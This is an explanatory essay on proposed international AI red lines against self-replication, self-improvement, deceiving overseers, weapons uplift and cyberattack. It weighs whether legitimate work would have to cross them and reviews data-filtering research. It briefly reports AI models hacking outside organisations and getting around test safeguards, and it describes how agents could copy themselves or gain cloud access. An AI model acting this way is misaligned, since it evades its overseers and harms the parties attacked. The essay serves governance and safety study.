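# Whether legitimate AI products or research need to cross proposed loss-of-control and weapons red lines

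## The proposed red lines and the claim that they cost nothing useful

AI red lines are proposed international bans on a few AI behaviours and uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, defines them as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Some of the bans concern loss of human control and would forbid an AI system to copy or improve itself without approval, or to mislead the people in charge of it. Others concern weapons and would forbid a system to help anyone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Critics object that such bans hinder a useful technology. Supporters reply that the bans are so narrow that no honest company or laboratory would miss what they forbid.

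### The texts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a short list of red lines to the US Senate's AI Forum in December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release, as regulators already require for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He conceded that "safe" was too general a standard to apply, so he proposed that developers should at least have to prove that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself and breaking into other computers, giving away classified information, or defaming real people. A system that crossed a line would come off the market at once, and its provider might be fined. For open-source systems, which anyone can download, the removal would apply to every copy, so each copy would have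 to register itself and carry code that let a regulator shut it down.

Three months later, leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere agreed on a longer list in Beijing, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, and they described the list as non-exhaustive.

The Global Call followed in September 2025, timed for the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's frequently asked questions (FAQ) page, since revised, lists ten examples of possible lines,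 but the organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

| Subject | Russell, 2023 | IDAIS, 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | No "self-replication" | No system able to do it "without explicit human approval and assistance" | No developing or deploying systems capable of it "without explicit human authorization" |
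| Improving itself | No line | Same rule, which extends to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities" | Same rule, for systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" |
| Deceiving those in charge | No line | No system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross another line | No line; the nearest forbids systems that pass for human without disclosure |
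| Weapons of mass destruction | No line | No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" them, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | No deploying systems that "facilitate the development" of them or violate those conventions |
| Cyberattack | No "cyberinfiltration of other computer systems" | No system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | No "uncontrolled release" of agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" |

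IDAIS adds a line against systems that act to "unduly increase" their own power and influence. The Global Call adds a "termination principle", under which nobody should develop a system that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of it. The Call's other examples concern nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, children's safety and mass persuasion.

### What the lines are meant to prevent

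Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct or stop it. Russell told the Senate that this could happen when engineers give a system a goal that leaves out something people care about, and the system pursues it regardless. He calls this the King Midas problem. His early example is the social media algorithm that was meant to maximise clicks and learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. A more intelligent system could also try to prevent people from interfering, acquire more resources and deceive people about its intentions, because these things would help it achieve its goal. He thinks language models make the problem worse, because developers train them to imitate human text and do not know what objectives they acquire in the process. A system would not need a body to act in the world, since it can send email, buy goods and services online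 (including DNA synthesis) and hire people to do what it cannot.

The loss-of-control lines apply to the points in that story where people could still step in. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and starts working copies of itself without human approval, would make switching off a single copy useless. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems that then develop still more capable ones, could produce a system that nobody has tested. Deception removes the warning needed by the developers, operators, evaluators and regulators responsible for knowing what a system can and will do. IDAIS ties its deception rule to its other four lines, so the rule covers much less than deception in general.

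The weapons red lines concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, usually abbreviated CBRN. The main worry behind these lines is that an AI system will help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Specialists call that help "uplift", meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use the AI system, compared with a stated baseline such as the same person using a search engine. Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Russell gave the senators the example of an AI system for drug discovery that researchers could easily repurpose to propose thousands of new, highly toxic compounds.

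The revised FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers cyberattacks in more detail than IDAIS did. Its minimum list includes mass password-phishing campaigns that a novice could run, attacks that an AI system carries out from start to finish against well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

The lines also differ in what counts as breaking them. Under an act prohibition, a developer is in breach only when the system does the forbidden thing. Russell's lines are of this type, although he wanted proof in advance. A capability prohibition applies as soon as a system is able to do the thing, whether or not it ever does, and IDAIS worded its rule on copying this way. A release prohibition bars developers from deploying a system with a given capability, or handing it over, without set controls. The Global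 Call's cyber example, which refers to "uncontrolled release", is almost purely of this type. It leaves room for trusted access, the practice of giving vetted users capabilities that stay blocked for the public.

IDAIS and the Global Call permit copying and self-improvement when a responsible human explicitly authorises a stated action. Their weapons lines have no similar provision, and none of the three texts contains an exemption for named actors or purposes, such as a government laboratory or a safety test. This is awkward for IDAIS in particular because it also calls for more red-teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or systems play the attacker to find weaknesses. Red-teaming relies on elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do so that the test does not understate its ability. To test a model against a weapons line, red-teamers therefore have to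 try to get the forbidden help.

### The objection and the reply

Fortune (2023) reported that September that Russell, before he took his list to the Senate, had complained to a festival audience that governments had heard for decades that "regulation stifles innovation" and had done nothing as a result. President Donald Trump now supports that objection to regulation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also grants that "we have to watch it".

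Trump objects to international rules in general. A more specific worry about red lines is that a rule against a catastrophe may also prohibit ordinary work that looks the same from the outside. For example, a cloud service starts extra copies of its software when traffic rises, a vaccine researcher has to know how a virus infects people, and clients pay security firms to break into their networks.

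At the press briefing for the Global Call's launch, Russell answered the general charge by saying that a country can use AI to develop its economy without "AGI that we don't know how to control", according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect. He called it nonsense that anyone who wants medical diagnosis must also accept "world-destroying AGI". He said companies could comply by "not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", much as the nuclear industry waited to build power plants until it had some idea how to stop them exploding.

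This answer works well for a hospital that wants help reading scans, but less well for a company whose business plan is AGI, which would have to wait for the solution to a problem that Russell regards as unsolved. He had also told the Senate that AGI, handled well, would have enormous economic value, so he accepts that waiting would delay that value and thinks the delay is justified.

The FAQ makes the claim more briefly, stating that red lines would prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". If "safe" means only that a project crosses no red line, this is true wherever the lines are drawn, and an engineer can't use it to work out whether her own project would be allowed to continue.

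A third version comes from Gabriel Wang, a data scientist at AI4NGO, an organisation that helps civil society groups use AI. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS, he attributes to "advocates" the argument that the lines are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. That describes their purpose, but rules with that purpose could still block legitimate work. Wang also cites analysts at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, for the view that such limits can build public trust and so make room for innovation. Russell similarly argues in his Senate statement that strict lines would push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable. These benefits might offset the loss of some useful products or research, but they don't show that nothing useful would be lost.

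The narrowness reply holds that red lines forbid only a few things and that no legitimate product or research needs any of them. Russell, Wang and the FAQ all lean towards this claim but don't state it so absolutely. The absolute version would fully answer the objection. It is also easy to test, because one lawful activity that has to cross a line is enough to refute it for that line. But the campaign has no agreed list of red lines, and words such as "substantially" and "unduly" are open to dispute. The examples also seem to have grown in number. Wang's summary of the campaign mentions neither mass persuasion nor the generation of child abuse material, while the revised FAQ has lines on both.

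### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The Global Call asked governments for an agreement on red lines that would be operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers had a slightly more modest timetable, in which states would endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February and define a fuller set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or treaty talks among a group of willing states. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had predicted "an uphill battle" at the launch. By early December 2026, no agreement of either kind had come to light.

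The nearest thing to one is a statement that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. Its first 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that AI could improve lives and advance science, but warns of serious risks and cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real-world computers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* traces that passage to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing. The leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want mandatory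 testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The world leaders' statement on frontier AI contains no prohibition. Its signatories want governments to meet when a system reaches a threshold, whereas a red line would forbid the system or the act. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is non-binding and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

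Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That is a real limit on use, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. Inside the United States, a nonbinding accord between the administration and AI companies received its first official deadlines on 3 December, including one for hiring external safety auditors by the end of the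 month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

Progress at the UN has been slow. In November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. Russia proposed the resolution, the United States and the European Union objected, and much of the dispute was over sharing technology. The draft excludes military uses and goes to the full Assembly this month. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Even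 on his schedule, a general framework would arrive about a year after the campaign's deadline for specific bans. Formal talks on autonomous weapons, which are also among the Global Call's examples, have gone on for far longer. On 21 November, states agreed to continue those talks until 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

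Whoever drafts the red lines will have to decide how much ordinary work they can affect. For each proposed prohibition, the drafters will need to know whether any lawful product or research has to do the forbidden thing. If so, they will also need to know what wording, permission or exemption would allow it, and how much that would weaken the protection.

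## How the wording decides what is forbidden

A ban on AI systems able to copy themselves covers software that has never done so, while a ban on AI systems that copy themselves does not. The reply that red lines are narrow can therefore be true of one wording and false of another with the same purpose. How much ordinary work a red line affects depends on four things, and the published texts are vague about all four: what it applies to, whose permission lifts it, where it sets the threshold, and who is exempt.

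### Act, capability or release

IDAIS used more than one form of prohibition in its short list. Its rules on copying, cyberattack and deception cover what a system "should be able to" do, so they are capability prohibitions. Its rule on power covers systems that "take actions", so it is an act prohibition. The weapons rule is harder to classify because it concerns an increase in other people's ability to design weapons. An unused model in a laboratory increases nobody's ability, but the increase might happen either when someone gets help from a model or as soon as they have access to one that would give it.

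The Global Call has the same problem in its definitions. Its FAQ divides red lines into uses and behaviours, but defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which confuses what a system does with what it can do. The examples are inconsistent too. The line on copying applies from development onwards, so a laboratory could break it without releasing anything. The weapons line applies only to deployment, so the same laboratory could keep a dangerous model for its own research. The cyber line restricts release, but the minimum list attached to it consists mostly of attacks, such as mass phishing. If a company releases an agent with controls and a customer still uses it for phishing, the company can't tell from the wording whether it has crossed the line.

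Stuart Russell and eight other members of an advisory council wrote in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This wording forbids the act of copying. They also want red lines on behaviour to apply whether or not a person asked for it. For example, an AI agent should not spy through webcams, even if spying would help with a legitimate request.

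The article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes red lines on use from stricter ones on behaviour. A line on use forbids people to deploy a system for mass surveillance, though the system may be capable of it, while a line on behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it is unable to conduct surveillance, even if a user orders it to or tries to trick it. "Unable" can mean that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and refuses every request for it. The article's example for biological weapons is a model that refuses. A developer would much prefer that reading because the model can keep the biology it needs for medicine, but anyone who gets past the refusal can get help with weapons.

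Coding agents, a common product, show how much depends on the form. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Suppose a company gives one its cloud account credentials so that the agent can rent servers to test its work, and that the agent could also use those credentials to start a second copy of itself.

| Form of the rule | Is the company in breach? | What would bring it into line |
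|---|---|---|
| Act: no system may copy itself without approval | Only if the agent starts a copy that nobody approved | Approving each copy, or stopping the agent from making any |
| Capability: no system may be able to copy itself without approval | Yes, from the moment the agent has the credentials | Withdrawing the credentials, or a technical lock that the agent can't get around |
| Release: nobody may release a system able to copy itself without set controls | Not while the company tests the agent internally; yes if customers get it without the controls | Adding the controls, such as a spending cap, activity logs and an off switch |

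Under the capability rule, the company may have to remove the feature that made the agent useful, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Some participants in the Athens Roundtable, a governance meeting held in London in December 2025, discussed a stricter rule. The Future Society's report on the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, includes a possible red line that would bar advanced models from large cloud computing services. This line would forbid the coding agent however well it behaved. Not all participants endorsed it, and some doubted it would work, since a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade a person to get access on its behalf.

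Capability rules are worth considering despite that drawback because they can apply before harm occurs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that regulate AI but host no leading developer. It found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting is tolerable for defamation, where a court can award damages afterwards, but much less so for a system that is already spreading copies of itself, because a fine would not bring it back under control.

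Russell's solution was to keep the act wording and require proof in advance. IDAIS also places the burden on developers, but would accept very different standards of proof, from "rigorous empirical evaluations" to "mathematical proofs". The OECD website article considers whether developers of many current language models could prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". It would send those developers back to the design stage, because the safety standard should depend on what humanity needs and not on what companies can manage. That position is defensible, but it undermines the reply that red lines are narrow. A ban on a single rare act, combined with a strict demand for proof, could keep many existing chatbots off the market, including ones that have never come close to the act. A company therefore needs to know the standard of proof as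 well as which acts are forbidden.

### Whose permission counts

Both campaign texts allow copying and self-improvement with human approval, but the Global Call leaves unclear what the human has to approve. It would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If the last four words apply to "replicating", the line would forbid systems that can make copies of themselves that nobody has approved, and a developer could comply by building in a lock that only a person can open. If they apply to developing and deploying, the line would work as a licensing scheme. Developers would need a licence to build any system that can copy itself, even one with a lock, but a licensed system could copy itself freely.

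The choice matters a great deal to the company with the coding agent, because it could build a lock itself but would have to apply for a licence from an authority that doesn't yet exist. Neither the Global Call nor IDAIS specifies whose approval counts, which might be that of the developer's engineer, the customer or a government official. If a customer's approval is enough, the rule is easy to follow but gives very little protection, because a careless or malicious customer can approve. IDAIS requires human "assistance" as well as approval, which could make its rule stricter for automated research.

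The words "under any circumstances" in the Global Call's definition of a red line seem to rule out permission of any kind. The definition is consistent with the red line on copying only if that line forbids unauthorised copying, which by definition nobody can authorise. The World Economic Forum list likewise forbids "unauthorized system access", so a security firm that breaks into a client's network with the client's consent does not cross the line. It is fairly clear who can consent to a break-in, because computers have owners, but much less clear who could consent to a self-improving AI system on behalf of everyone it might affect.

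Permission can also become a formality. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight satisfies a red line. In a discussion of military AI, they added that an inspector would struggle to tell whether a person had reviewed a machine's decision or approved it without review.

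### How much is too much

Most of the lines depend on a word of degree. IDAIS forbids systems to increase their power "unduly" or mislead their designers "consistently", so a model that occasionally misleads its testers may comply. On weapons, IDAIS forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design them, while the Global Call uses the word "facilitate". A chatbot that gives clear explanations of basic chemistry may facilitate a weapons project slightly without substantially increasing anyone's ability. The Global Call's line is also wider because it covers the development of weapons, which includes making them, whereas IDAIS mentions only design.

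The World Economic Forum group also chose "facilitate" but limited its red line to helping "malicious actors". It admits that this is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. The Athens participants discussed a broader safeguard, which The Future Society describes as technical guardrails that would stop AI systems from generating any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that "could be used" to manufacture a weapons agent. Read literally, that covers industrial chemicals with a known military use, regardless of who asks or why.

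A dispute on the forum LessWrong was about this question of degree. Soon after the campaign's launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used *Charbel Raphael's Shortform* to report on a UN Security Council debate about AI. Segerie, who is the executive director of CeSIA and a lead organiser of the Global Call, quoted the Secretary-General's demand that AI "never lowers the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons". A critic who posts as habryka replied that AI had already crossed this line, since current systems help with biological weapons by a small but nonzero amount. He asked whether the Secretary-General therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

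Segerie answered that the campaign had never advocated that line. He called exact wording "pretty finicky" and said a dedicated negotiation had to settle it. The organisers had left specific lines out of the call because they were unsure of the wording and he thought some versions would do more harm than good.

This did not satisfy habryka, who objected to the examples in the campaign's FAQ. He wrote that the weapons line was "arguably already met", and he saw no natural threshold for self-replication because models keep getting better at the relevant tests. To show how little the format rules out, he made up three red lines, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of "any substantial fraction of the population". He thought all three were terrible policies with no clear trigger, and he could not see how they differed from the campaign's examples.

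Segerie replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. He said that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 per year, and that having a figure matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower. A treaty could state the principle and leave the numbers to a technical body, which would update them as the science advanced. He also pointed to thresholds that OpenAI had already written. One is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

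Segerie is right that a line doesn't have to follow a natural boundary. A drink-driving limit could be slightly higher or lower and still work, but only because the police can measure alcohol. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power requires a similar kind of measurement, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is mostly missing for AI. Engineers in those industries, according to the paper, can estimate how often a system will fail because they can specify in advance how it might fail. This isn't possible for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. The paper adds that a capability is only a source of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and how well the target is defended. It concludes that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern for biological weapons but lacks the numbers needed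 to enforce it consistently.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is more promising because a company could check it against a calendar, though people would argue about what counts as a generation. But crossing it would require OpenAI to halt further development only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is much weaker than an unconditional ban.

On weapons, habryka has the stronger argument. Segerie could disown the Secretary-General's line, but "facilitate" in the campaign's own example has the same defect, because any help at all seems to count. "Substantially increase" would meet that objection, provided that someone decided what counts as substantial. On copying, habryka is right about the capability, which improves by degrees. The OECD website article considers self-replication easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.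 That is true of the act, since an unauthorised copy is either running or not. A ban on the act would therefore have a fairly clear trigger, while a ban on the capability would need a technical body to choose one.

A technical body would solve the drafting problem, but the reply that the red lines are narrow would remain unproven until that body had done its work. Until the threshold is set, the campaign can't assure a vaccine company that its research will be permitted. Segerie had conceded in an older comment that red lines so far were "largely vague" and "not yet implementable".

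### Who is exempt

Unlike permission, an exemption covers a person or purpose in advance, so nobody has to approve each action. The campaign texts contain no exemptions, but the wording of related proposals creates some. The OECD website article would have AI systems refuse "all requests" for help with biological weapons, but then explains this as never giving such help to "an unauthorised user", so an authorised user could presumably get it. The World Economic Forum limits the rule to "malicious actors", which in effect exempts everyone else. This would spare honest researchers, but the AI system or its provider would have to work out who is honest.

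The same group says that red lines should apply consistently across contexts, places and times. But it also suggests that its ban on physical attacks by AI systems might exempt regulated military uses that comply with the laws of war. Drafters will find it hard to refuse powerful governments such exceptions, and each exception makes it harder to persuade other governments that the line is universal.

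### How to judge a proposed line

The World Economic Forum group also says that the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, and that crossing the line should be a severe harm that society obviously finds unacceptable. It acknowledges that several of its own examples fall short of these criteria, including those on weapons advice, defamation and discrimination. According to The Future Society, the Athens participants also considered whether proposals were clearly defined, technically measurable and politically feasible. They thought any limit on self-improvement would be contentious because AI companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. Some suggested that government AI safety institutes could help set the thresholds.

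The OECD website article suggests that drafters first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. Its proposed rule against power-seeking shows why the cases matter. The rule would forbid any action that gives an AI system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which might well include a coding agent renting a bigger server because its user asked for one.

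These criteria help drafters write a rule that a court or an inspector could apply, but they give little attention to what the rule would cost people doing lawful work. The requirement that a breach be obviously unacceptable comes closest. Even so, it concerns the worst cases, and a line can describe those well and still cover harmless activities. The World Economic Forum group in fact wants compliance to be demanding, well beyond adding a simple filter to a system's outputs, because it hopes that red lines will raise engineering standards. Five further questions bring out the cost for any particular product or experiment:

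1. **Does the activity do the forbidden act?** A coding agent that tests a website on a rented server copies the website and not itself, so it does not. An agent that starts more copies of itself to finish a job sooner may well do so.
2. **If not, does it need the capability?** An activity that needs only the capability is safe under an act prohibition but not under a capability prohibition. Under a release prohibition, it depends on who gets the system and with what controls.
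3. **Is there a substitute?** An ordinary script with a fixed limit might start the servers instead of the agent. If the substitute does the job about as well, the ban costs little, even though the original product would have crossed the line.
4. **Would permission or an exemption save it?** If the line already includes permission, as the copying lines do, an approved activity doesn't cross it. If drafters would have to add an exemption for legitimate work, the original line was too wide and the narrowness reply was wrong about it.
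5. **What would that cost?** Approval takes time, and small laboratories may not be able to get a licence. An exemption also weakens the protection, because anyone who can pass as an exempt researcher gets the help that the rule was meant to deny them.

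## Whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones

Prohibiting a capability does little harm if developers can leave it out and keep everything their customers want. They mostly can't do this with agents' ability to copy themselves. They can leave out much of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but this tends to remove some ordinary biology too.

### The skills behind self-copying

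An agent that copies itself does so by combining skills it learned for other work, so nobody has to train it specifically to self-replicate. People pay for nearly all of those skills.

| Skill | Why a customer wants it | What it adds to self-copying |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | Building and repairing software | Writing the program that installs the copy |
| Running servers | Keeping a website up and adding machines when traffic rises | Preparing a machine for the copy |
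| Handling accounts and payments | Ordering supplies or renting computers within a budget | Paying for the machine |
| Recovering from errors | Finishing a long job without calling for help | Getting past a failed installation |
| Reaching its own model files | Rarely wanted, except by people who run the model themselves | Supplying the thing to copy |

Companies want a coding agent to write programs, set up servers, pay for them, and recover from a failed installation on its own by reading the error message and trying again. An agent would use the same skills to copy itself. If a developer weakened any of them enough to prevent that, the agent would be worse at its job.

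The last row depends more on access than on skill, since copying a file is easy. A commercial model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, usually sit on the developer's servers, where the agent has no permission to read them. Customers have little reason to want it to have that permission. But people who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may well ask an agent to install the same model on a second machine, and the agent needs the files to do that.

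The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) grades self-replication from 0 to 5. At level 0, a system copies a file within its own working folder. At level 1 it starts new processes on the same machine, at level 2 it copies itself to a neighbouring virtual machine, and at level 3 to a remote one. System administrators do all of this with other software every day. A second scale grades how well a copy survives, and its lower levels include background services and scheduled restarts, which are just as ordinary. Techniques for hiding deep inside an operating system appear only near the top of this scale, and few customers outside security testing could use them.

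If a regulator takes "able to copy itself" to mean having the skills to do so, the rule would forbid nearly every good coding agent. If the rule covers only agents that also have access to their own model files, a developer can comply by locking the files away. This narrower rule restricts industry much less, but it becomes less reliable as agents get better at breaking into computers, because a skilled enough agent could get access to the files itself.

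### How closely hazard scores follow general ability

Self-copying might be a special case, so it helps to know whether models that do well on ordinary tests also do well on tests of hazardous knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for 26 chat models, which newer models have long since overtaken. They combined each model's scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions, into one general score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

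Ren and colleagues found that models' hazardous knowledge correlated with their combined score on twelve ordinary benchmarks at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They report these correlations as negative because their scoring counts ignorance of weapons as safety. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average. That comparison is a little unfair, since a score built from twelve tests is less noisy than any single test, but hazardous knowledge clearly rose with general capability.

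Part of the correlation may come from the format of the test. WMDP's questions approximate dangerous knowledge without containing it. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a low score suggests that a model can't help with a weapon, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to reason through the steps of making one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A generally capable model can pick up such tricks, so its hazard score partly measures test-taking skill.

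More recent studies find the same pattern on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which covers only ten models, one factor accounts for 95% of the variation on a set of cybersecurity tasks, so a model that is good at one of those tasks is usually good at the others.

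These studies make the 2024 weapons result more believable, but they don't update it. The biosecurity group SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index, so someone could calculate a current figure by comparing the two.

Biological hazard scores may also follow general ability because some of the tests require programming. Every task in the test described in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* required Python, and programming was where models most consistently beat PhD biologists. The biologists were most competitive on a task that called for biological creativity, which SecureBio thinks may be the more relevant measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also cautions that a single number can't fully describe a model, because some models are, for example, strong at coding but weak at interpreting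 images.

But correlations only show what happens by default. Developers train most models on much the same internet text, so a model that learns more from it learns more virology along with more history. Researchers can only find out whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones by trying to separate them.

### Filtering the training data

Language models learn by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. A developer can filter that collection by running a program over every document, discarding those that look hazardous, and training a new model on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this with several models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Their filter flagged documents containing listed terms, and one version sent some of the flagged documents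 to a second program for further checking. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models did worse on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, but some methods applied after training reduced those scores further. On a harder version, in which a model can't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

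The removal was unusually hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected only after training. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the protections added after training but did not affect the filtered models.

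Filtering has a different weakness, because a model can still use a fact it never learned if a search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read the document without the model. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so for a technical paper that the person couldn't have understood alone. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried.

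Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about CBRN weapons. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop at that setting. More aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The team left the durability of the effect to future work.

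Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien's team built catches 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. O'Brien's team chose to remove too much rather than too little. A microbiologist using the model might notice the missing knowledge, though someone using it to write essays won't.

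Several later experiments measure the damage to neighbouring subjects by using medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because models small enough for most researchers to train know too little about weapons to give a clear result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little biology knowledge and nothing noticeable in other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training as it did with a standard unlearning method. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for much larger commercial models, although the trend may not continue that far.

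In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by both filtering out medical text and periodically training the model to do badly on some of it. At about one billion parameters, their model needed 20 times as much retraining as a model that was only filtered before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Its performance suffered nearly four times as much on biology questions as on general ones, though only about a seventh as much as on medical ones. Some damage to performance on biology is hard to avoid because the subject overlaps with medicine.

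Measurements of this kind are too inconsistent to support a legal standard of durability. Glarou and Jaggi found that a model protected by filtering alone caught up after roughly 100,000 tokens of retraining, measured by how well it predicted the text of medical papers. O'Brien's filtered models resisted up to about 300 million tokens of retraining, measured by how well they answered questions on biological threats. A regulator who asked for "1,000 times more retraining" would also have to specify the test.

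Shilov and colleagues tried another method, in which a model stores an unwanted subject in a reserved part of its network that the developer later deletes. They used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. General learning became 6% less efficient, and the removal lasted about as well as removal by strict filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach can produce two models from one training run, so a developer could give vetted researchers the complete version and everyone else the reduced one.

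### Unlearning, refusals and outside filters

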